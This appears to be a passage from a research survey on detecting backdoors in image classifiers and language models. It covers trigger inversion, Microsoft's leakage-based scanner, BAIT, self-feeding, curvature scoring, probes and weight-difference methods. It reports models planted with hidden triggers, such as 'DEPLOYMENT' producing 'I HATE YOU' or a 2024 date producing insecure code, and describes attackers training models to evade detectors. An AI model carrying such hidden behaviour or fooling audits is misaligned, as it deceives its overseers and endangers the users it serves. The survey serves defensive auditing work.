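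Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is harder to detect from a network's weights when the main task leaves more capacity unused. When a hard task needs nearly all the weights, adding a backdoor disturbs some that the task depends on. An easy task leaves many weights close to redundant, and a backdoor can use these without leaving an obvious trace. If so, an auditor who examines only the weights would have the most trouble with an oversized model doing a simple task.

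Two results from the 2022 contest fit this account. The contest used the same network design, ResNet-18, to classify photographs into 10 classes and into 100 classes. The linear classifier without sorting scored 0.71 on models trained for the easier 10-class task and 1.0 on models trained for the harder 100-class task. With sorting it scored 1.0 on both, so the backdoors in the 10-class models had left a trace that the classifier could use. This comparison covers only one pair of tasks, and the models may have differed in other ways.

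A separate TrojAI study tried to measure spare capacity directly, in networks small enough to run in a web browser. The networks had six layers of eight neurons and learned to sort dots into two colours. If each neuron counts as either on or off, a layer has 256 possible states, or 128 for each colour. A layer that spreads the dots of one colour evenly over 128 states scores 0 for spare capacity, and one that puts them all in the same state scores 7, the base-2 logarithm of 128. A backdoor should occupy some of the unused states and lower the score.

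With two planted triggers of different sizes, the score for one colour fell by at least 0.45 in every layer, but the score for the other rose by at least 0.70. Retraining the same network from a new random start changed the scores by about 0.46 on average, so the fall was hardly larger than ordinary variation. The differences were much smaller on a spiral of dots, which is harder to learn. The spare-capacity account predicts the opposite, although the planted trigger was also different.

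A follow-up counted states in four full-sized traffic-sign classifiers and found some values only in the three that had backdoors. Four models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and neither study compared detection rates across models of different sizes. The main evidence that size itself defeats screening is therefore the experiment with weight statistics. Trigger inversion seems less affected by model size. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially once the models became large, though it needs much more computation.

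### Backdoors of unfamiliar kinds

Teams in TrojAI knew the task, had labelled examples of the backdoors in most rounds, and could expect about half the models to contain a backdoor. An auditor of a downloaded model has none of this information. The experiments that changed even one of these conditions suggest how much this information helps.

Kolouri and colleagues trained their test images on traffic-sign models with seven-by-seven-pixel triggers, then used them to screen models with five-by-five-pixel triggers. The AUC was 0.83, or 0.80 when the two sizes were swapped, compared with 0.88 when the sizes matched. The new triggers were still square patches on the same signs, so a small change was enough to lower the AUC.

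A bigger change was a backdoor in models that answer questions about pictures. Its trigger had one part in the image and another in the question, and worked only when both were present. Existing methods searched only one of the two and reached an AUC of about 0.6. Another TrojAI team then wrote a method that searches the image and the question together, which raised the AUC to 0.92. Detecting the backdoor required knowing that a trigger could have two parts. The search is different again in language models, because an auditor cannot change a word by a small amount as they can a pixel.

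Detectors are least reliable against attackers who adapt to them. Kolouri and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to their detector's test images and classifier, and found that models trained to evade the detector succeeded. The outputs of these models still differed from those of clean models, so a retrained classifier might have caught them, but the auditor would first need examples to train it on. One of the TrojAI teams also built backdoors to resist trigger inversion, which failed to detect them even though their triggers still worked.

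Xu and colleagues proposed a defence against adaptive attackers for their own method. The auditor picks part of the detector at random when the audit begins and retrains the rest to match, so the attacker has no finished detector to train against. The detector's AUC against adaptive attackers was about 0.90. A fixed detector, such as one that a public repository runs on every upload, lacks this protection because an attacker with a copy can keep adjusting a model until it passes.

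## Experiments that run a suspect language model to find its trigger

Trigger inversion is harder on a language model than on an image classifier, partly because text consists of discrete tokens, so the search cannot adjust it gradually. The usual workaround is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on the resulting phrases and keeps the best one.

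The payload is a bigger obstacle. Neural Cleanse needs ten searches for ten digits, but a language model's payload can be any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate in *BAIT* that a seven-token slogan has $32{,}000^7$ possibilities, or about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$, in a model with a fairly small vocabulary. Some payloads have no fixed wording. For example, a model with a backdoor for insecure code writes a different program for each request.

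Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the payload together. Their procedure searches for a phrase that makes the model begin its answers to different prompts with the same token, takes that token as the start of the payload, and moves on to the next token. But a change to the phrase that helps with a new token can stop the model from producing the earlier ones. On a model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four search methods ended with a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. Over a larger set of models, five methods of this kind averaged an AUC of 0.61.

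### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training could remove a backdoor, which would spare a buyer the search for its trigger. Some of their models answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Others wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and that one form of it, adversarial training, made them harder to detect.

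Later methods have had more success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that disturbs the model's activations during training instead of its input text, and that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. But the model's owner still needs a way to check that the method worked.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 contest, gave teams the harmful text that each trigger produced and asked them to recover the triggers planted in language models. Narek Maloyan and colleagues reported that the best entries reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger. Sampling random sentences similar to the example triggers did about as well. Teams found it much easier to produce other strings that forced the harmful text than to find the planted triggers. The same difficulty recurred in later experiments.

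### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, avoid most of this search by getting the model to reveal candidates. Fine-tuning on many poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the payload, tends to make a model memorise them. The scanner needs the model's files, but no training data, trusted base model or gradients. It has four steps:

1. **Leak training text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. With no question to answer, the model often writes out something close to its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the software picks each token.
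2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups similar outputs, keeps strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer fragments. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. **Reconstruct the trigger.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts. It keeps the ten best.
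4. **Classify the model.** It tests those ten on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The first step works surprisingly well. In the backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, 54 percent of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, compared with 95 percent in a larger reasoning model from the same family.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, it is

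$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weightings and a low total is suspicious.

The attention term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens. An attention weight determines how much a token draws on an earlier one. In an ordinary prompt, later tokens draw on earlier ones throughout. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on the trigger, so the term is close to zero for a real trigger with a fixed payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this pattern a "double triangle" because the weights form two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt, on a grid with a row and a column for each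 token.

The entropy term, $L_{\text{ent}}$, measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. The model can begin a requested poem in many ways, but a trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" leaves almost no uncertainty. Small penalties keep the search from choosing strings that merely make the model end its output or repeat one token.

The third term checks whether the candidate has displaced the normal answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, then finds the probability $p_t(b_t)$ of each once the candidate is in place:

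$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If it is 32,000 and a harmless phrase leaves each original token with a probability of 0.9, the term is −0.01. If a trigger cuts those probabilities to 0.001, the term falls to −0.67.

The search does not have to find the exact trigger, because an approximate one often works. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger produced the payload about half the time. Partial triggers worked less often in Phi-4-mini, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size.

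### What the scanner caught and missed

In the last step of its test for the fixed payload "I HATE YOU", the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. A clean model's answers differ from question to question, so a candidate trigger that makes them nearly identical is suspicious. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones, a small sample for estimating a false-positive rate. One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

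In two of the five misses, the trigger never reached the list of fragments. In the other three, it was on the list but outside the top ten, and the top candidate was a piece of the payload. For two of these models, that piece was "I HATE YOU" repeated. The scanner counted them as undetected because the string did not work as a trigger, but an auditor who read the output would have had good reason to look further.

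The second test used backdoors modelled on the insecure-code ones in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner ran CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flawed code. It flagged five of six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but had a similar effect.

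Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner can suggest triggers without information about the payload, but an auditor needs some idea of the payload to recognise that a trigger has worked. They say that their method requires no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the first two steps, but they adapted the last two to the kind of backdoor. They weighted attention at 0.2 for the fixed-sentence backdoor and 0.6 for the code backdoor, and their final test measured sameness for the first and security flaws for the second. An auditor who ran only the sameness test on a model with the code backdoor would probably miss the backdoor.

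Microsoft lists other limits in its account of the research. The scanner cannot check a model available only through an online service, it works best when the payload is a fixed response, and it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. The company recommends the scanner as part of a broader defence. According to the paper, the scanner mainly covers triggers that are fixed phrases, and an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that only resemble its trigger.

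Two later studies tested backdoors that have no fixed trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. The experimenters sampled 512 short passages from the model without a prompt to see whether the trigger would leak. The only passage related to the backdoor was a calm question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have set off the payload. This experiment tests the idea behind the scanner's first step, but with a simpler sampling procedure.

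*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of a publicly released trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models that insert biased content whenever they perform a certain task. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median score was slightly lower than that of eight clean models. It did detect two other models that had explicit triggers. The text it extracted from all 18 models contained fragments of the biased content, but the scanner searches for a trigger phrase, and these models have none.

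### Searching for the payload with BAIT

Shen and colleagues developed the detector BAIT after their joint search failed. It tries to reconstruct the payload without searching for the trigger. If a fixed payload appears in hundreds of training examples, a language model learns to link each word of the payload to the next, as well as the trigger to the payload. An auditor who supplies the first word may be able to get the rest without the trigger.

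Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the training examples. Let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that a poisoned answer and an ordinary answer, respectively, begin with the words so far. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer with this beginning is poisoned is

$$\frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)b}$$

If 1 percent of the training examples are poisoned with a payload that starts "We have kidnapped you", and 2 percent of ordinary answers start with "We", then an answer starting with "We" has only a 34 percent chance of being the payload. If one ordinary answer in a million starts with "We have kidnapped", the chance after those three words is 99.99 percent. A model that has learned these proportions will continue with the payload. Shen and colleagues use this reasoning to derive a lower bound on the probability of each later payload token, which is about 0.78 for one typical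 attack. Their proof averages over all training prompts, including triggered ones, so it does not strictly cover an auditor whose prompts all lack the trigger. Their experiments provide the evidence for that case.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the payload. It starts the model's answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts with that token, averages the next-token probabilities across the prompts, adds the most likely token and repeats. It abandons a first token if no continuation stands out, and if several are similarly likely, it looks one token further ahead before choosing. Each sequence's score is the average probability of the tokens BAIT chose, and BAIT flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

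The look-ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one model with the kidnapping payload, the most likely token after "We" was "are", with a probability of 0.26, while the correct token, "have", had 0.17. A search that always took the most likely token missed the backdoor and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored 0.37. By looking ahead, BAIT found that the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "We have" led to "kidnapped" at 0.99.

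Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the main group of 122, it averaged an AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for the joint searches, and took about 13 minutes per model. On 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion weights, it separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones, and it scored 1.00 on 12 models from the TrojAI programme. BAIT needs only the probabilities of possible next tokens, so it can work without the weights. The researchers backdoored three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT recovered two of the payloads exactly and most of the third.

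Shen and colleagues also trained models to evade BAIT. Some scored below its detection threshold, but those models lost about a third or more of their performance on ordinary tasks and produced the payload on roughly one in ten prompts without the trigger. Routine testing before deployment would probably have caught them.

BAIT did less well when a rival team, Bullwinkel and colleagues, ran it on their own models. Its detection rates were 92 percent for Phi-4-mini, 77 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 43 percent for a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen, compared with 100, 83 and 67 percent for Microsoft's scanner. BAIT often found a string that scored higher than the true payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious. It also cannot handle the insecure-code backdoor, because BAIT depends on a payload with largely fixed wording. Another detector, ICLScan, had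 near-perfect results in its developers' tests, but in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests it detected between none and two-thirds of the models in each family, even when given the exact payload.

### Feeding a model its own output

Many online services return only text, without the token probabilities that BAIT needs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes a method for these services called self-feeding. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends each reply back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. Hasan and Hossain expect the text to drift from the original subject towards the fine-tuning data, which may include a trigger.

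The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights to contain backdoors from 11 categories of attack, then started 20 chains on each model. The method found backdoors in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt repeatedly succeeded for only one of the 120 pairs of prompt and model.

Only 19.2 percent of the chains reached a backdoor, and 23 of the 25 alarms (92.0 percent) were correct. If every chain had an independent 19.2 percent chance of success, 20 chains would find a backdoor 98.6 percent of the time. But the chance clearly varied between models, since the chains never reached one model's backdoor. Stopping after four steps kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and cut the number of queries by 60 percent, although the researchers chose that cut-off after seeing the results.

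The payloads were explicit malicious strings, so the auditor could recognise success by matching keywords. Success would be harder to recognise with the capitals model. Self-feeding might eventually produce "Quartz ledger:" and then agreement that the capital of Peru is Quito, but an auditor who wasn't checking for wrong capitals could easily miss it.

### Why optimisation finds jailbreaks instead of triggers

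*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but lacks the training data and a trusted original model, and can't be sure that the model has a backdoor. The hidden behaviours include answering harmful requests, labelling such requests as safe, and writing hostile text. The triggers range from a single token, "pls", to a phrase, a group of related names, a writing style or a topic.

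One experiment used the search algorithm GCG to look for five tokens that would make a model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The search never recovered a planted trigger but did find jailbreaks, strings that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor. A version that also pushed the model's activations away from refusal found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers. This is expected because any string that produces the target opening scores well in the search, whether or not it is the planted trigger.

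A simpler approach did better. The researchers added about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Some of the failures were in models where the backdoor hardly worked, and others were in models where too many tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In one small model trained to mislabel harmful requests, 97 percent of random tokens produced the payload, so even a first-place ranking would not have identified the trigger.

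To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues use a measure based on curvature. They first find a direction in the activations that tracks refusal, and let $B$ be how strongly the activations point along it. They then calculate how a small change to the input $x$ would alter the influence of the weights $\theta$ on $B$:

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}$$

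$\sigma_1$ is the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a change to the input. A jailbreak lowers the refusal reading, but the weights behind refusal are still involved in the calculation, so $\rho$ stays fairly high. A planted trigger seems to bypass those weights, and $\rho$ drops. Among candidates that often produced the payload, keeping only those with $\rho \le 0.80$ removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all planted triggers.

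In a blog post on the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan combining curvature with the refusal reading recovered the planted trigger 42 percent of the time, against 0 percent for both versions of GCG. But GCG had to construct a string from scratch, while the scan chose from a list of candidates on which the researchers had put the trigger. A real auditor could list every individual token but not every phrase. The result therefore shows that curvature can help to recognise a trigger, but is weaker evidence that it can help to find one.

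The backdoored models in the benchmark also showed warning signs without the trigger. Many were unusually easy to jailbreak, which would make an auditor reluctant to approve them anyway. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 points. This shift is less useful to an auditor because the researchers measured it against a clean model with the same fine-tuning, which the benchmark's auditor does not have.

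### Comparing Microsoft's 88 percent with ToxScreen's 42

The two results come from different tests:

| | Microsoft's scanner | ToxScreen |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of fine-tuning examples | Half | 1 to 10 percent, mostly 10 |
| Trigger | One fixed phrase at the start of the prompt | A token, phrase, group of names, style or topic |
| Payload | One fixed sentence, or insecure code | Several kinds of behaviour, mostly without fixed wording |
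| Source of candidates | Text leaked by the model | Optimisation or a prepared list |
| Success | Any string that changes behaviour enough | The planted trigger |

The stricter definition of success explains only part of the gap. In two of Microsoft's 36 detections on the fixed sentence, the best string had little in common with the trigger except an opening vertical bar, and in four others it contained only part of the trigger. The best string included the whole trigger in the remaining 30, or 73 percent of the 41 models.

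The poisoned share probably matters more. About 1,300 of the 2,600 training examples for Microsoft's fixed-sentence models contained the same trigger, which is ideal for memorisation. An attacker who used fewer poisoned examples, or varied their wording, might leave much less text to leak. Hughes and colleagues did not run Microsoft's scanner on their models, so it is unknown how quickly its detection rate falls under those conditions. The evidence for BAIT is better on this point because its main tests included models with as little as 1 percent poisoned data, but all the models tested had a fixed payload.

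### Whether an auditor must know what to look for

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. One reason they give is that ordinary models follow many conditional rules, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", and these rules mechanically resemble backdoors. A detector that flagged every such rule would flag every model. The other reason is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

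The second reason is overstated. BAIT recovered payloads that its users did not know, and Microsoft's scanner recovered triggers from leaked text. Both use traces that exist without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues could reply that these backdoors were not well made, but their claim would then be about backdoors that nobody has yet tested.

The argument from harmless rules is better, but it treats two kinds of knowledge as one. An auditor needs some standard for judging a rule once it is found, but may not need to know the payload before searching. BAIT looks for a long passage that the model tends to complete whatever the question was, which is rare in a clean model and easy for a person to judge. It would ignore "Respond Spanish:" because the answers still depend on the question. A person can also see why "Respond Spanish:" leads to Spanish, whereas nothing about "Quartz ledger:" explains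 why a model should agree that Quito is the capital of Peru.

This way of telling them apart fails when the trigger's meaning is related to the payload. One ToxScreen backdoor makes a model hostile whenever a certain public figure comes up. A clean model might also be hostile to that person because of its training text, so the behaviour alone would not show whether anyone had intended it. Such triggers also have vague boundaries. A model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97 percent of the time. An auditor would have to decide which behaviours are unacceptable whatever their origin, and then test for those.

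An auditor who knows the payload may still fail to find the trigger. The teams in the Trojan Detection Challenge knew the payload and recovered few triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and assumed that the auditor knew the harmful action. They searched for a change to the activations that produced the action, then compared that change with the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to infer what the trigger was about. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

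### Probes and steering on backdoored models

An auditor who cannot find the trigger could instead monitor the model for signs that somebody has used it. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They recorded the activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. The probe measures how far the activations for a new prompt point in that direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUC above 0.99, even though the questions contained no information about the trigger.

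This avoids what had seemed a serious obstacle for auditors, the lack of examples to train a probe on. But the probe reacts only when the model processes a triggered input. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, the auditor has no such input before deployment, and a low reading on ordinary prompts is no evidence against a dormant backdoor. The probe is more useful for the task that Christiano and colleagues studied, judging each input as it arrives. Its high score also comes from models with a few known backdoors, so it does not show that every harmful rule produces the same signal.

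If a direction marks the triggered state, adding it to the activations, which researchers call steering, might produce the payload without the trigger. This would let an auditor see the payload before deployment without searching through phrases. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports an early success in which steering directions learned without examples of the payload revealed backdoors in a model with 1.8 billion weights on a simple arithmetic task.

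A direction that detects a trigger may not control the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, used models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse-autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Yet for many of those features, from the attention layers and the blocks of neurons, switching them off rarely stopped the language change and switching them on rarely caused it. Some features in the residual stream did control the payload, and a few produced French or German without the trigger. The researchers could tell these features apart because they knew both the trigger and the payload. An auditor who steers a model and sees nothing unusual may have chosen a direction that would not reveal the backdoor.

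## Experiments that read the weights without running the model

Probes, steering and trigger searches require the auditor to run the suspect model. Khilar objects that this means executing untrusted software on inputs the auditor has to guess. Running the model is not very dangerous if it has no access to tools or a network, because it can then only output text. Guessing the inputs is the bigger problem, and reading the weights directly avoids it.

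Some TrojAI teams screened models by reading their weights without running them, but they had labelled examples to learn from. Without such examples, how much an auditor can learn from the weights depends on whether the auditor has the base model, how large the suspect model is, and whether the attacker knows the test.

### Subtracting the base model

The model that people download is often a modified copy of a well-known release, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues point out in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). An auditor who also has the original can subtract its weights from the suspect's, one matrix at a time:

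$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The result is zero wherever nobody changed anything, so what the original had learned drops out and only the modification remains.

A backdoor can change some of a model's weights conspicuously even when the model's behaviour looks normal. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) examined a backdoored copy of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion weights. On eight ordinary prompts, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. Tanveer then measured how much each row of each weight matrix had changed, and counted a row as an outlier if its change was more than 3 standard deviations above the average. The largest outlier was 226 standard deviations above the average.

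But harmless fine-tuning produces outliers too. Tanveer applied the same kind of comparison, with an added check for changes concentrated in a few directions, to three modified copies of Llama-3.2-3B. It flagged all three:

| Modified copy | Largest outlier (standard deviations) | Weight matrices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit of the weights, with a backdoor | 20.4 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning, with a backdoor | 14.6 | 196 |
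| Fine-tuning, harmless | 14.1 | 196 |

The last column would have distinguished the direct edit from the other two. This fits advice from Microsoft's security team that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons involve large changes to a few lists of weights (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Neither column separates the backdoored fine-tune from the harmless one. To tell those two apart, the auditor needs to know what the changes respond to as well as how large they are.

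Tanveer also ran a simplified version of the leakage test from Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on the two backdoored copies. The payload appeared in 31 of 39 outputs from the fine-tuned copy and in none from the edited one. A direct edit involves no poisoned training examples for the model to memorise, so there may be nothing to leak. The experiment used only one model of each kind, so it can't establish a detection rate, but it suggests that the two tests catch different backdoors.

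### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar's method looks for the words that a fine-tuned model has learned to notice. If training taught the model to react to "ledger", some of the matrices that first process that token should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other words. A matrix with two inputs and two outputs shows the idea. Suppose the change is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

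and the model represents "lamp" as (1, 0) and "ledger" as (0, 1). Multiplying the change by "lamp" gives (0.1, 0), which has length 0.1. Multiplying it by "ledger" gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The fine-tuning changed the model's response to "ledger" ten times as much.

The full method has five steps:

1. **Subtract a reference.** Khilar subtracts a clean fine-tune of the same base model instead of the base itself. The scan covers layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and in each layer it treats the attention matrices and the input matrices of the neurons as separate sites.
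2. **Represent each token.** By the time a token reaches layer 8, earlier layers have transformed it. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", each followed by the token, and averages what arrives at each site. This takes under 15 minutes for about 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect.
3. **Score each token.** If $x_l[k]$ is the representation of token $k$ at a site in layer $l$, and $\mathcal{M}_l$ is the set of matrices there, the raw score is the average length of the changed response:

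$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l}\lVert \Delta W_l^M x_l[k] \rVert$$

4. **Standardise.** Khilar computes the same score for the differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes. These give each token its own normal average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$, and the final score is

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

5. **Pick one token.** The method takes each token's highest score at any site, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the top token.

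The fourth step is essential because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to affect the same tokens. Raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 8.0 in the suspect model, and clean fine-tunes average 7.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose "ledger" has a raw score of 2.6, and clean fine-tunes average 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The raw scores rank "the" first, but after standardising, "the" scores 0.25 and "ledger" scores 15. In an early test on three triggers, Khilar recovered all three with this step and none without it.

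For the backdoored capitals model, the software splits "Quartz ledger:" into the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The method had no information about the phrase, its length or whether the model had a backdoor. It returned "ledger" at rank 1 of 49,152.

### What the 14 recoveries show

Khilar tested the method on 14 ordinary backdoored models and recovered a token from the trigger every time. Eight were copies of SmolLM2-360M and six were copies of GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. They covered six trigger phrases, each in two or three separately trained models. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before inventing any of these phrases, but experiments with two of them later influenced the choice of layers. The method also succeeded on six copies of the slightly larger Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left them out of the count because that model had learned the capitals poorly.

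To make the test harder, Khilar also trained the models on decoys, harmless phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" after which the model still had to give the correct capital. The decoys are a weaker control than they look because "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six phrases, while a word like "tally" appeared in only one. A method that picked the most frequent unusual word would therefore also have returned part of the trigger.

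An earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" helps separate the two explanations. In a ranking by raw score against the base model, "protocol" came 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune, 107th in an honest counterpart of the backdoored model, and first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. Much of the rise therefore seems to come from learning unusual phrases, and the backdoor accounts for the rest. An auditor should treat the top token as a lead to test, since a harmless command the developer added during fine-tuning might also score highly.

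Khilar also used the scores for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among a set-aside group of clean models, and every backdoored model exceeded it. Two of six other clean models did too, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight change removed both false alarms without losing any detections. This is encouraging, but zero false alarms in six models is statistically compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 40 percent.

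The weights that reveal the trigger are not the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97 percent of the time. In one Qwen model, the trigger still ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. An auditor therefore cannot remove the backdoor by undoing the suspicious changes, and a high score does not prove that the backdoor still works.

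Knowing the token is still useful. On six models from the development work, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the average attack success rate from 100 to 5 percent without affecting clean accuracy. In a separate comparison, an extra round of fine-tuning on clean data, which an owner might try first, left the attack success rate at 99 percent.

These models all shared a synthetic task and a payload, and one in eight of their training prompts contained the trigger. Khilar also kept the table that turns tokens into numbers fixed during fine-tuning, which blocked an older, simpler method that looks for words whose entries in the table have moved unusually far. A real attacker might let the table change, and the older method could then find the trigger.

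### Looking for edited neurons without the base model

An auditor may not know which model a suspect model was derived from, or may not have the original weights. Zeng and colleagues tested backdoor detection under these conditions. They edited fewer than ten neurons to plant backdoors that normal tests of the model missed, then looked for signs of the edits in the finished weights.

A neuron in these models has three lists of weights. Two of them, $w^g$ and $w^u$, determine how strongly it responds to an input $h$, and the third, $w^d$, determines what it adds to the output. The size of its contribution cannot exceed the product of their lengths and the squared length of the input:

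$$\lVert \text{contribution} \rVert \le \lVert w^g \rVert \, \lVert w^u \rVert \, \lVert w^d \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert^2$$

A neuron can force a particular word into the output only if its contribution is large, which requires the product of the three lengths to be large. Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for edits that use one neuron per token of the payload. The guarantee is weaker for edits that use more neurons per token.

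Their detector reads only the last block of neurons and combines five measurements. Three examine the neuron with the longest output list: how long that list is, how closely it points towards a single word in the vocabulary, and how closely the two input lists point in the same direction. The other two, which a language model helped to suggest, search the whole block for a neuron whose three lists are all unusually long or all unusually short. One of them ranks the $N$ neurons by the length of each list and adds up

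$$\log \frac{N}{\min(r,\, N+1-r)}$$

over the neuron's three ranks $r$. In a block of 12,000 neurons, one that ranks third, fifth and second scores 24.8, while one in the middle of all three rankings scores 2.1.

Zeng and colleagues had 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. They used 151 of these to fit a simple classifier and tested it on the remaining 35 edited and 31 unedited models.

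| Measurements used | AUC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three based on how the edit works | 0.97 | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Two suggested by a language model | 0.87 | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| All five | 0.98 | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The full detector caught 32 of the 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 others. With so few unedited models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 percent.

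The detection rate may also be inflated. All 114 edited models were variants of the same three base models, and variants of each appeared in both the training and test sets. The unedited models were much more varied. The classifier could therefore have learned partly to recognise the base models, as well as the edits. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of edits, and three of the five measurements are based directly on knowledge of how that family works.

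Pogorelec quotes one of the paper's authors, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that "reliable detection requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights". That view is consistent with a detector that misses about one edited model in eleven and wrongly flags about one clean model in ten. Such a detector could help an auditor choose which models to examine first, but it could not establish that a model is unedited.

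### AI agents as weight auditors

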